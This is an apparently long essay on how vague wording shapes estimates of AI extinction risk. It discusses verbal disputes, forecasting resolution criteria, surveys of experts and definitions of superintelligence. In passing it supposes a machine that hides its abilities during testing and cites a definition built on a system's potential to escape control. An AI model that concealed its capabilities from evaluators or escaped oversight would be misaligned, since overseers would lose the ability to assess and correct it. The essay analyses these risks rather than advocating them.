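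Vagueness affects the denial of the claim as much as the claim itself. Our listener gives the claim a 4% chance of being true on every reading and a 30% chance of being true on at least one. The denial, "no superintelligent AI will kill us this century", therefore has a 70% chance of being true on every reading and a 96% chance of being true on at least one. Both ranges are 26 points wide because the same borderline outcomes produce them. A critic who refuses to count those outcomes as doom can't count them all as survival either.

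Low confidence is also different from low probability. Someone who gives the claim 1% is very confident that it is false. If vagueness required us to be unsure, it would count against 1% as well as 99%, and a person who moved from 1% towards the middle would become more worried about AI.

Ngo's warning against confidence about superintelligence is a better argument, because it is about our lack of good models and doesn't depend on how clearly we speak. A precise prediction about what a superintelligence will do on 21 December 2060 would be at least as doubtful as a vague one. We can sometimes be confident of a result without a detailed model. A beginner at chess can be sure that she will lose to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves, but she can rely on the results of thousands of earlier games, and we have no such record for a superintelligence. The warning is therefore a serious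 objection to giving the claim 99%, and equally to being just as sure that we will be fine.

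## When a disagreement about doom is only about words

One person might give a probability of 90% to the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us, and another might give it 5%. They may expect very different futures, or they may expect much the same future but mean different things by "superintelligent" or "kill". A disagreement that exists only because people use a word differently is a *verbal dispute*.

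The best-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel circles the trunk, keeping it between them. His friends argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answers that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

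Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), notes that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. If the friends disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, they would be arguing about the animal. He adds that a dispute can be verbal even if vague words have sharp but hidden boundaries, as epistemicists believe. Two people who know a man's exact height but disagree about whether he is tall are still arguing about the word "tall".

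### Chalmers's test

People often can't define the words they use, so asking for definitions is an unreliable way to find out whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require any definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word on which the parties still disagree, and which is part of their original dispute.
3. If they find one, they disagree about more than words. If there is none, the dispute is verbal.

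As a rough guide, a disagreement that remains after dropping a disputed word is part of the original one if settling it either way would settle the original too. Two people who argue about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, and have trouble finding anything else to disagree about. If the restated disagreement contains another suspicious word, the two sides can drop that word too.

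Chalmers also proposes a "subscript gambit" for arguments about what something is. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using "freedom" and call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their disagreement is not only about words. If they agree on everything about both abilities, Chalmers says that asking which is *really* freedom is only asking how people use the word, or how they should.

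The test has an exception for disagreements that can't be stated in other words. Two people might agree about a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they ban "conscious", they can argue about whether the mouse has experiences, but that is the same question. Once they have banned every such word, they can't state their disagreement, yet it doesn't seem to be verbal. Chalmers calls concepts like this *bedrock*, and suggests "ought", "conscious" and "exist" as candidates. He thinks they are rare. If two people disagreed about whether a vehicle was a car but agreed about everything else concerning it, we would take their disagreement to be about the word "car".

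Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), before he wrote his book with Soares. He borrows the idea from a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. If one person says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound and another denies it, each should say what they mean without using the word "sound". One turns out to mean vibrations in the air, and the other means somebody's experience of hearing.

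Yudkowsky also warns that a shared word can hide a disagreement. He guesses that if we asked a group of futurists whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other on agreeing. If we banned the phrase and asked what they expected to see, they might describe very different things. Yudkowsky tells people to describe what they would observe and how it works. He is stricter than Chalmers in also telling them not to invent a new word for it, which seems to rule out the subscripts.

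### Three disputes about AI

When people agree on what AlphaZero can do but disagree about whether it is superintelligent, their dispute is only about the word. Both sides accept that the program taught itself chess, Go and shogi, plays them better than any human, and does nothing else. They may also disagree about whether its method of learning would work for medicine. That is a real question about AI, but answering it wouldn't settle their dispute. Whatever the answer, one side could still say that AlphaZero itself only plays board games, and the other that three games are enough.

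Using subscripts to separate the two meanings gives the same result. Let "superintelligent₁" mean far better than any human in at least one domain, and "superintelligent₂" mean far better than any human in virtually all domains. AlphaZero is superintelligent₁ but not superintelligent₂, and nobody in the dispute denies either claim.

Whether uploaded people would be survivors is a harder question. Suppose two people know that the scanner destroys a woman's body and that the upload remembers her childhood. If they stop using the words "survive", "die" and "same person", they may still disagree about whether the upload is conscious. Chalmers thinks that such a disagreement can be real even if nobody can state it in other words. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that no real question about consciousness remains once we know how a mind functions. On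 Dennett's view, if we knew everything about the upload's abilities and reports, there would be no further question about whether it is conscious.

Even if both people think the upload is conscious, they can disagree about what to do. Let "survive₁" mean that a person's memories and character continue, and "survive₂" that her living body does. They agree that the woman will survive₁ and won't survive₂, but one thinks survival₁ is all she has reason to want, and the other would never let her enter the scanner. The subscripts make it clear that they disagree about value.

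The remaining question is whether she will wake up in the computer. "Wake up" is close to a synonym for "survive", so the parties have to ban it too. Someone who believes that there is a further fact about personal identity will say that the parties have reached bedrock, while a follower of Parfit will say that they have no facts left to disagree about. Chalmers's test can't settle which view is right because, as he acknowledges, we need some other way to tell whether we have reached bedrock or are only arguing about a word.

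The disagreement over whether a system that outmatches humanity would kill everyone is about what will happen, however the parties define their terms. Suppose they stop using the words "superintelligent", "outmatch", "AI" and "kill". They can still ask whether anyone would be left alive if a company ran a program that planned, persuaded and invented better than all the world's governments and companies together. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody would be. Christiano thought that such a system might care about us a little and leave most people alive. They can also ask narrower questions, such as whether the program would pursue goals incompatible with our survival, or whether people would notice in time to switch it off.

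Many arguments about AI are partly about words. Suppose one person puts the chance that a superintelligent AI will kill us at 90%, and another puts it at 5%. Both think there is a 60% chance that humanity will live on without power, but only the first counts that as "killing us". The first also thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die, while the second puts that chance at 5%. So of the 85 percentage points between them, 60 come from the word "kill" and only 25 come from what they expect to happen. They would quickly discover this if they stopped using the word.

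### When the choice of word matters

A verbal dispute can be worth having. If a treaty banned superintelligent systems, a company could lose a product worth billions because of how a court interpreted one word. Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* gives an example from tax law. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, and the state's tax bulletin counts burritos as sandwiches, so two people who know exactly what is in a burrito can still have a reason to argue about whether it is a sandwich.

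The people arguing about burritos understand each other but disagree about how to use "sandwich". Kocurek thinks this is a practical disagreement, like one between people with incompatible plans. He distinguishes it from a misunderstanding, in which one person might say that Bancroft went to the bank, meaning the one with money in it, and another might deny it because he is thinking of a river bank.

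Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call an argument over how to use a word a *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chilli, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about the taste, but the choice of word still matters because they will probably stop adding spice if they call the chilli spicy.

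Waterboarding is a more serious example. One speaker calls it torture, following the United Nations definition, which covers severe suffering inflicted to punish people or get information from them. Another says it isn't, following a former practice of the US Justice Department, which applied the word only to pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. Plunkett and Sundell point out that both can be right, each in their own sense of "torture", while disagreeing about which sense people should use when they decide how to treat prisoners.

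This is compatible with Chalmers's test. He doesn't count a disagreement about how to use a word as part of the original dispute, so these arguments count as verbal under the test, but he agrees that some of them are important. Words carry associations, so people who hear an act called torture will feel differently about it.

Likewise, two people who have seen all the test results for a new model may argue about whether to call it "superintelligent" because one wants the public to be alarmed and the other doesn't. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett include how to make a vague term precise among the things speakers negotiate this way.

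Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine disagreement about values. This seems right, at least about AI. People can disagree about whether to ban a machine without disputing what any word means, and lawyers can negotiate a definition without caring what happens to the machine. The choice of definition could still matter, though, because it could decide what the company may build.

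Some writers on AI risk have given up defending "superintelligence" as a word for a machine that could outthink all of humanity. They expect people to keep using it for systems that are brilliant at a few tasks, because people want a word for those too. They advise anyone who wants to protect a concept to give it a clumsy name that nobody would use in casual conversation. Others think this gives up too easily, because the established definitions already exclude today's models. One of them admits, though, that a group that keeps its own definitions while other people change theirs may end up with a language that outsiders can't follow.

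The advice works best in technical arguments, where people will put up with a clumsy name like "superintelligent₂". It works less well in laws and public warnings, which need words that people already know. People who write laws or warnings may have to argue about what "superintelligence" should mean.

### The charge of changing the meaning

Internet of Bugs accuses people who warn about superintelligence of taking advantage of its unclear meaning. According to the essay, they wait until somebody objects and then reinterpret what they said to make the objection look unreasonable. The most damaging version of this charge is that they argue for a modest kind of superintelligence and then draw conclusions about an extreme kind. An argument with this fault would look like this:

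Premise 1: Companies will probably build a superintelligence (a machine better than every human at almost every mental task).

Premise 2: If a superintelligence (a machine smarter than all of humanity together) tried to kill us, it would succeed.

Conclusion: Companies will probably build a machine that would succeed if it tried to kill us.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because the bracketed descriptions differ. To show that someone has argued this way, a critic has to find evidence that supports only the modest meaning and a conclusion that needs the extreme one. The critic also has to check that the person hasn't given a separate reason to think a machine of the modest kind would be, or would become, one of the extreme kind.

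The essay's own example is that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes superintelligence both as smarter than humanity collectively and as better than every human at almost every mental task. Internet of Bugs illustrates the difference with chess. A program can beat every human at the game, but humanity collectively was smart enough to conceive of such a program and make it work by trial and error. The essay also quotes the book's warning that a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill us, which requires a very powerful machine.

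Internet of Bugs has therefore found two descriptions that don't match, and the conclusion depends on the stronger one. This is a good reason to read the book's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument changes meaning partway through. The essay quotes no passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence for a modest machine as evidence for an extreme one. It also takes some of its most extravagant examples from other people. If one writer predicts a modest machine and another predicts an extreme one, they disagree, but neither has changed the meaning of a word.

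Yudkowsky and Soares can best reply by supplying the missing step, which is how a machine that outdid each of us at mental tasks might soon lead to one that outdid all of us together. Designing AI is itself a mental task, so a machine that was better at it than any engineer could help design a still better one. Its owners could also run thousands of copies at high speed.

This reply replaces a suspected trick with a prediction that critics can dispute on its merits. They could argue, for example, that progress might depend on slow experiments or on more computer chips than anyone can make. The reply also depends on reading "better than every human at almost every mental task" in the demanding sense. A machine that was second best at everything would be a worse engineer than the best human engineers, and might not speed up their work much.

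The chess example supports the reply. Inventing the first chess program took a lot of thought, so a machine that beat every human at nearly all mental tasks could probably have invented it. Internet of Bugs finds such a machine conceivable only if "mental task" means the kind of question used to test AI systems. The essay criticizes the book for not defining the term, but few readers would take it to mean only test questions.

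### Refuting the weakest version

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by refuting the version of the claim that is easiest to refute and concluding that the claim is false. For example, a sceptic might point out that Deep Blue never hurt anybody when his opponent was talking about a machine whose general abilities exceed humanity's.

Internet of Bugs comes close to doing this too. The essay attacks the story of "Roko's Basilisk", a future AI that tortures copies of people who didn't help to create it, and the idea that an AI could simulate every thought any human has ever had. It concedes that some people who worry about AI reject every version of the Basilisk, but still treats the story as typical of the powers they imagine AI having. An AI could kill us without either power, for example by releasing a lethal virus.

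The essay's argument from chaos theory is more relevant, and it is a reasonable objection to anyone who says that a superintelligence would be certain to win. But Internet of Bugs also calls the machine that people fear "a faith-based fantasy", and chaos theory doesn't rule out a machine that would be very likely to win. We can be confident that July in Cairo will be hotter than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day next July.

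A sceptic who refutes one version of the claim should say which one. He should also either show that his opponent holds that version or give reasons to reject the others. Otherwise the claim could still be true in the sense his opponent means.

Internet of Bugs advises people never to debate those who warn about superintelligence. The essay says an honest debate would mean stopping them after every sentence to ask what each ambiguous term meant, which isn't feasible. Under Chalmers's test, the critic only has to ban the word "superintelligence", so that his opponent can't change its meaning, and ask what the machine will be able to do.

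## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

In September 2026 several AI researchers gave public warnings, some of which would be much easier to check than others. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years.

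If humanity is still here after three years without regulation or a slowdown, that will count against Williams's claim. No particular year can count against Irving's claim in the same way. Christiano's phrases don't specify how likely the loss of control is, what would qualify as one, or when it would happen.

### Resolution criteria and the clairvoyant

Forecasters try to prevent later arguments by writing *resolution criteria*, rules set in advance for which events will make a forecast count as right or wrong. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For a robotaxi company, "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or picking up a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. A question about the first paying passenger has only one answer. Question writers on the forecasting site Metaculus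 also set such criteria in advance.

*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who suggest forecasting questions, recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A forecast passes if a clairvoyant who can see every future event, but never uses her own judgement, could say whether it came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because she wouldn't know how much influence the US must lose for it to count as a decline.

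A clairvoyant who could see the future could not judge the claim that a superintelligent AI will kill us without being told whether "kill" covers uploading. The clairvoyant could judge the claim "Fewer than 5,000 human beings will be alive on January 1, 2100", as long as it came with a rule for whether uploads count as human beings.

The clairvoyant has more trouble judging causes. She knows everything that will happen, but under the but-for test, whether AI caused a death depends on what would have happened without AI, which isn't a future event. A forecast that AI will *cause* some number of deaths therefore needs a further rule or a referee.

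Exact criteria can also miss the point of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked in a May and June 2026 survey whether safety concerns would lead the US, the UK or the EU to restrict a new AI system's first public release by 2030. The median expert gave this a 50% chance. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who had expected governments to start restricting access to advanced models could reasonably think she had been right, but the question was still open under its criteria.

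### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the Forecasting Research Institute's best-known attempt to define the end of the world by exact criteria. It brought together 169 people, a mix of experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about near-term politics and economics. The participants argued in teams and revised their estimates. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median estimates for AI.

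| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction: AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

A world with 4,999 people left isn't literal extinction, but the clairvoyant could count them.

Both groups answered the same questions, so the wording can't explain why the experts' figures are about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. But wording matters almost as much as expertise here. When the question changed from catastrophe to extinction, the superforecasters' figure fell to less than a fifth of what it had been, and the experts' to a quarter. A newspaper that compared the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction with the experts' 12% for catastrophe would report a more than thirtyfold gap, much of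 it due to the different outcomes.

Adding a condition to the claim can also change how likely people think it is. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who took part gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, compared with 0.225% without that condition. The experts gave 6% and 2%. The follow-up left "extinction" undefined, and that change could account for some of the rise, though the condition is the more obvious explanation.

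Even with exact criteria, we may learn little about who was right. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that survival until 2100 would barely distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.4%. If you began with equal confidence in the two figures, survival should raise your confidence in the lower one from 50% to only 50.7%. Questions that resolve earlier can help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. So far, neither group's record gives us much reason to prefer its figure for 2100.

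### Three wordings in one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each participant who reached the questions about extinction answered one of three versions of the question. The first asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the results.

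| Version | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because if we lose control of AI and this destroys us, then AI advances have destroyed us. A consistent person can't think the second version is more likely, yet its median is twice as high.

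The medians differ partly because people like round numbers, and many answered 5% or 10%. The median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of people say at least 10%. That share differed by only four points, which could be chance with groups of 1,321 and 661 people, so the medians exaggerate the difference. The six-point difference between the first version and the one with a time limit is probably not chance, but the medians don't show it.

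The answer format also matters. The same survey asked all participants to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first version in the table, even though "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and they had to assume that machines would outdo humans. They may have given lower figures because they had to leave room for the good outcomes.

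Asking different people can change the answer much more than rewording the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of a public event at Harvard was asked nearly the same question, the median fell in the 40–60% range. These people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, so they were hardly typical. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but no change of wording in the AI Impacts survey moved the median from 5% to 50%.

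### Estimates published in 2026

AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, using answers researchers had given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the first wording had risen to 10%. The wording was the same, so either opinions had changed or different people had answered. Only about 10% of the researchers invited had responded. The shift in answers was also small. Across all three wordings, 51% of participants gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% a year earlier, which was again enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

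Wording had a much larger effect in the new round. The researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do every job, so the second date should not be 56 years after the first. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of nurses and judges, and find it harder to imagine replacing them than automating a list of tasks.

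The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used the same threshold for a catastrophe as its 2022 tournament. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% from 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the later panel had different members and was asked to assume a speed of progress.

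Lowering the threshold raises the estimate sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050, compared with 1% for the deaths of 10% of humanity if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The same panel gave both answers in the same survey, so the difference here comes from the question.

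Some researchers use "catastrophic" for events nearer the lower end. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify if it caused large enough losses. The 272 experts in that study judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of reaching this level within five years. This result does not mean that 10% of humanity is about to die.

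Changing the wording of a question can also make a disagreement nearly disappear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compared people who were worried about AI with people who weren't. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics mainly doubted that the worst would happen this century, but they weren't confident that AI would turn out well.

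That study's organisers wanted to follow Ord's definition of existential catastrophe more closely but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an inescapable dystopia, so they counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Their definition excluded an AI that took power forever, ran a booming economy and kept people alive, although many people who worry about AI have something like this in mind.

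### Definitions written for use

Forecasters, legislators and campaigners also have to say which machines they mean. The table gives the main conditions of five definitions, the first three of AGI and the last two of superintelligence.

| Where it appears | What the machine must do | AlphaZero? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Pass a test of human-like conversation, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | No |
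| Metaculus, "general" AI | Pass a long and hostile conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car | No |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
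| US Senate bill, 2025 | Work autonomously on broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially be able to change itself so as to escape control | No |

All five exclude AlphaZero, as the researchers' definitions of superintelligence do.

The two Metaculus definitions consist of particular tests, so the clairvoyant would have little trouble judging whether a system met them. But a system could pass the tests and still be useless at most jobs, or it could transform the economy without assembling a model car, which is one of the tests.

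*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines outperforming a professional as beating her on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in her occupation. Nobody will test every occupation, so the question is whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This passes the clairvoyant test, because someone who could see the future would know the result of the vote. But the panel members still have to judge whether a system meets the definition, so a forecaster has to predict their judgment as well as what machines will be able to do.

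The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its wording is close to the strictest definitions that researchers use. The Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is less strict in one way, because a machine that only matches people in most domains can qualify. However, its definition also requires a potential to escape human control, so a harmless machine that was more intelligent than everyone but couldn't alter itself would not be a superintelligence.

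The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, uses the term in its title. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises concern how a company is run, so a company could keep them without anyone deciding whether a system such as AlphaZero counts as superintelligent.

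### Two scores on one day

A number does not always settle what a definition leaves open. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive puzzles, like video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both scores were correct. The foundation got the lower one with the standard set-up it uses to compare models from different companies. For the higher one, the model used features that OpenAI had designed for managing information during long tasks. A forecaster who had said that no model would reach 90% in 2026 would have been right under one set-up and wrong under the other, so she would have had to specify the set-up in her resolution criteria.

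People disagreed about whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus disputed it. They could all accept both scores and still disagree, because no agreed rule connects a score on puzzles with general intelligence. For example, even a score of 100% would not show whether Astra was better than a good lawyer at nine tenths of her work, which matters under the expert panel's definition. If everyone had agreed beforehand that 95% under any set-up would count as AGI, the score would have settled whether Astra was AGI in that sense.

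### The claim as a forecast

With every term fixed, the claim might read:

> If an AI system beats teams of specialists at 18 or more of 20 listed tasks before January 1, 2060, fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive ten years after the first system does so.

The forecaster gives this claim a probability and publishes the task list, the teams and the scoring rules. An "AI system" means one set of weights, however many copies are running and whatever tools they use. A "human being" means a living member of *Homo sapiens*, so uploads and frozen bodies don't count. If no system passes before 2060, the forecast is void.

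Publishing the details matters because even ordinary words can be unclear. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a survey that defined a high-level machine as one that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", because most professions are not the same as the professions most people have.

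Each choice in the forecast leaves something out.

| Part of the claim | Choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | The first system to pass | A later system that turns out to be the lethal one |
| "superintelligent" | Beats the teams at 18 of 20 tasks | A machine that is brilliant only at designing viruses |
| "AI" | One set of weights | Several models that could pass only by working together |
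| "will" | Within ten years, after a pass before 2060 | A slower catastrophe, or a machine built in 2061 |
| "kill" | No cause named | Whether the AI was responsible |
| "us" | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | The deaths of almost everyone, and permanent disempowerment |

The most worrying case the forecast leaves out is a machine that kills everyone before anyone has tested it, or after hiding its abilities during the test. The original claim would then be true, but the forecast would be void.

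If the claim leaves out the cause, the clairvoyant doesn't have to apply the but-for test, but an asteroid could make the forecast come true. This may not matter much in practice. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear war only a 0.074% chance of reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. A forecaster who gives her version of the claim a 10% chance can hardly be thinking mainly of asteroids and ordinary wars. If the threshold were the death of 10% of humanity, other causes would be far more likely to meet it, so the criteria would need a rule for deciding what caused the deaths.

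Some forecasts also depend on a condition, which readers have to keep in mind. In Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, 368 people gave a combined figure of 35% for AI being responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Someone can accept that figure and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Williams's 70% assumes that governments and companies don't act, so if they do act and we survive, he will not have been wrong. A forecaster should therefore say whether she is assuming that policy stays as it is. In Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, one reader points out that some optimists may give low figures because they expect regulation to prevent a disaster, in which case it would be absurd to cite those figures as a reason not to regulate.

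Armstrong and colleagues warn that making a prediction precise often shows how little it rules out. For example, the argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance doesn't rule out powerful AI, because a machine could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet. They also advise against making predictions precise in ways that strengthen a favourite argument or weaken a disliked one. An opponent could easily test a forecast against 20 tasks that no machine will ever master, then declare it void.

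A better approach is to publish several forecasts with different thresholds, such as the deaths of 10% or half of humanity, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a separate forecast about loss of control. If one fails, a sceptic can say that version of the claim was false, while the others remain open.

### Acting before the words are settled

We don't always have to wait for such forecasts before we act. If somebody shouts that something is wrong with the gas, you open a window and leave without asking whether he means a leak or a faulty boiler, because both call for the same action.

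The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that there is a 10% chance that a superintelligent AI will kill us, and she can't find out whether he means that it will kill everyone, kill most people, or permanently disempower humanity. She is considering a rule that AI companies must be able to shut down their models quickly. She thinks the rule would reduce the risk from 10% to 9% on any of these readings. If she would accept the rule's drawbacks to reduce the risk of any of these outcomes by even a tenth of a percentage point, the rule is better than doing nothing, whichever he meant.

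Some evidence suggests that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about the danger. The experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction through AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But when the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. Portfolio reports that 72% of researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more research on AI safety, although only about half gave the worst outcomes a chance of 10% or more.

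Agreement is harder to find when the action requires large sacrifices. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of an imaginary $50 billion budget for all work on such threats. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Neither survey question measured what participants would give up to slow development. Another reader of Hanania argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is convincing for a shutdown rule, but less so for a worldwide halt that would also delay new medicines.

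Sometimes the readings call for different actions, and then the minister does have to choose between them. Suppose she can fund either a sealed refuge where 10,000 people could live for decades, or a stock of masks and medicines that would save 50 million people in an engineered plague but would be useless against a machine determined to kill everyone. The refuge may be the better choice if "us" means the human species, because it could prevent extinction. But it would save almost none of the people now alive, so if "us" means them, she should buy the masks and medicines. She can ask the adviser which outcome he thinks is 10% likely, but she also has to decide which loss she most wants to prevent.

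A ban on superintelligence also needs a settled definition of the term. If "superintelligent" means better than every human at something, the ban would cover chess programs. If it means smarter than humanity collectively, regulators might have to let a company continue until its machine was too powerful to stop. The Senate bill deals with this by using the amount of computation in training, which is easier to measure. Developers would have to submit any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations for government evaluation, whether or not anyone thinks it is superintelligent. This threshold would exempt AlphaZero, which needed far fewer calculations, but it would also exempt a small model that had learned to design plagues.
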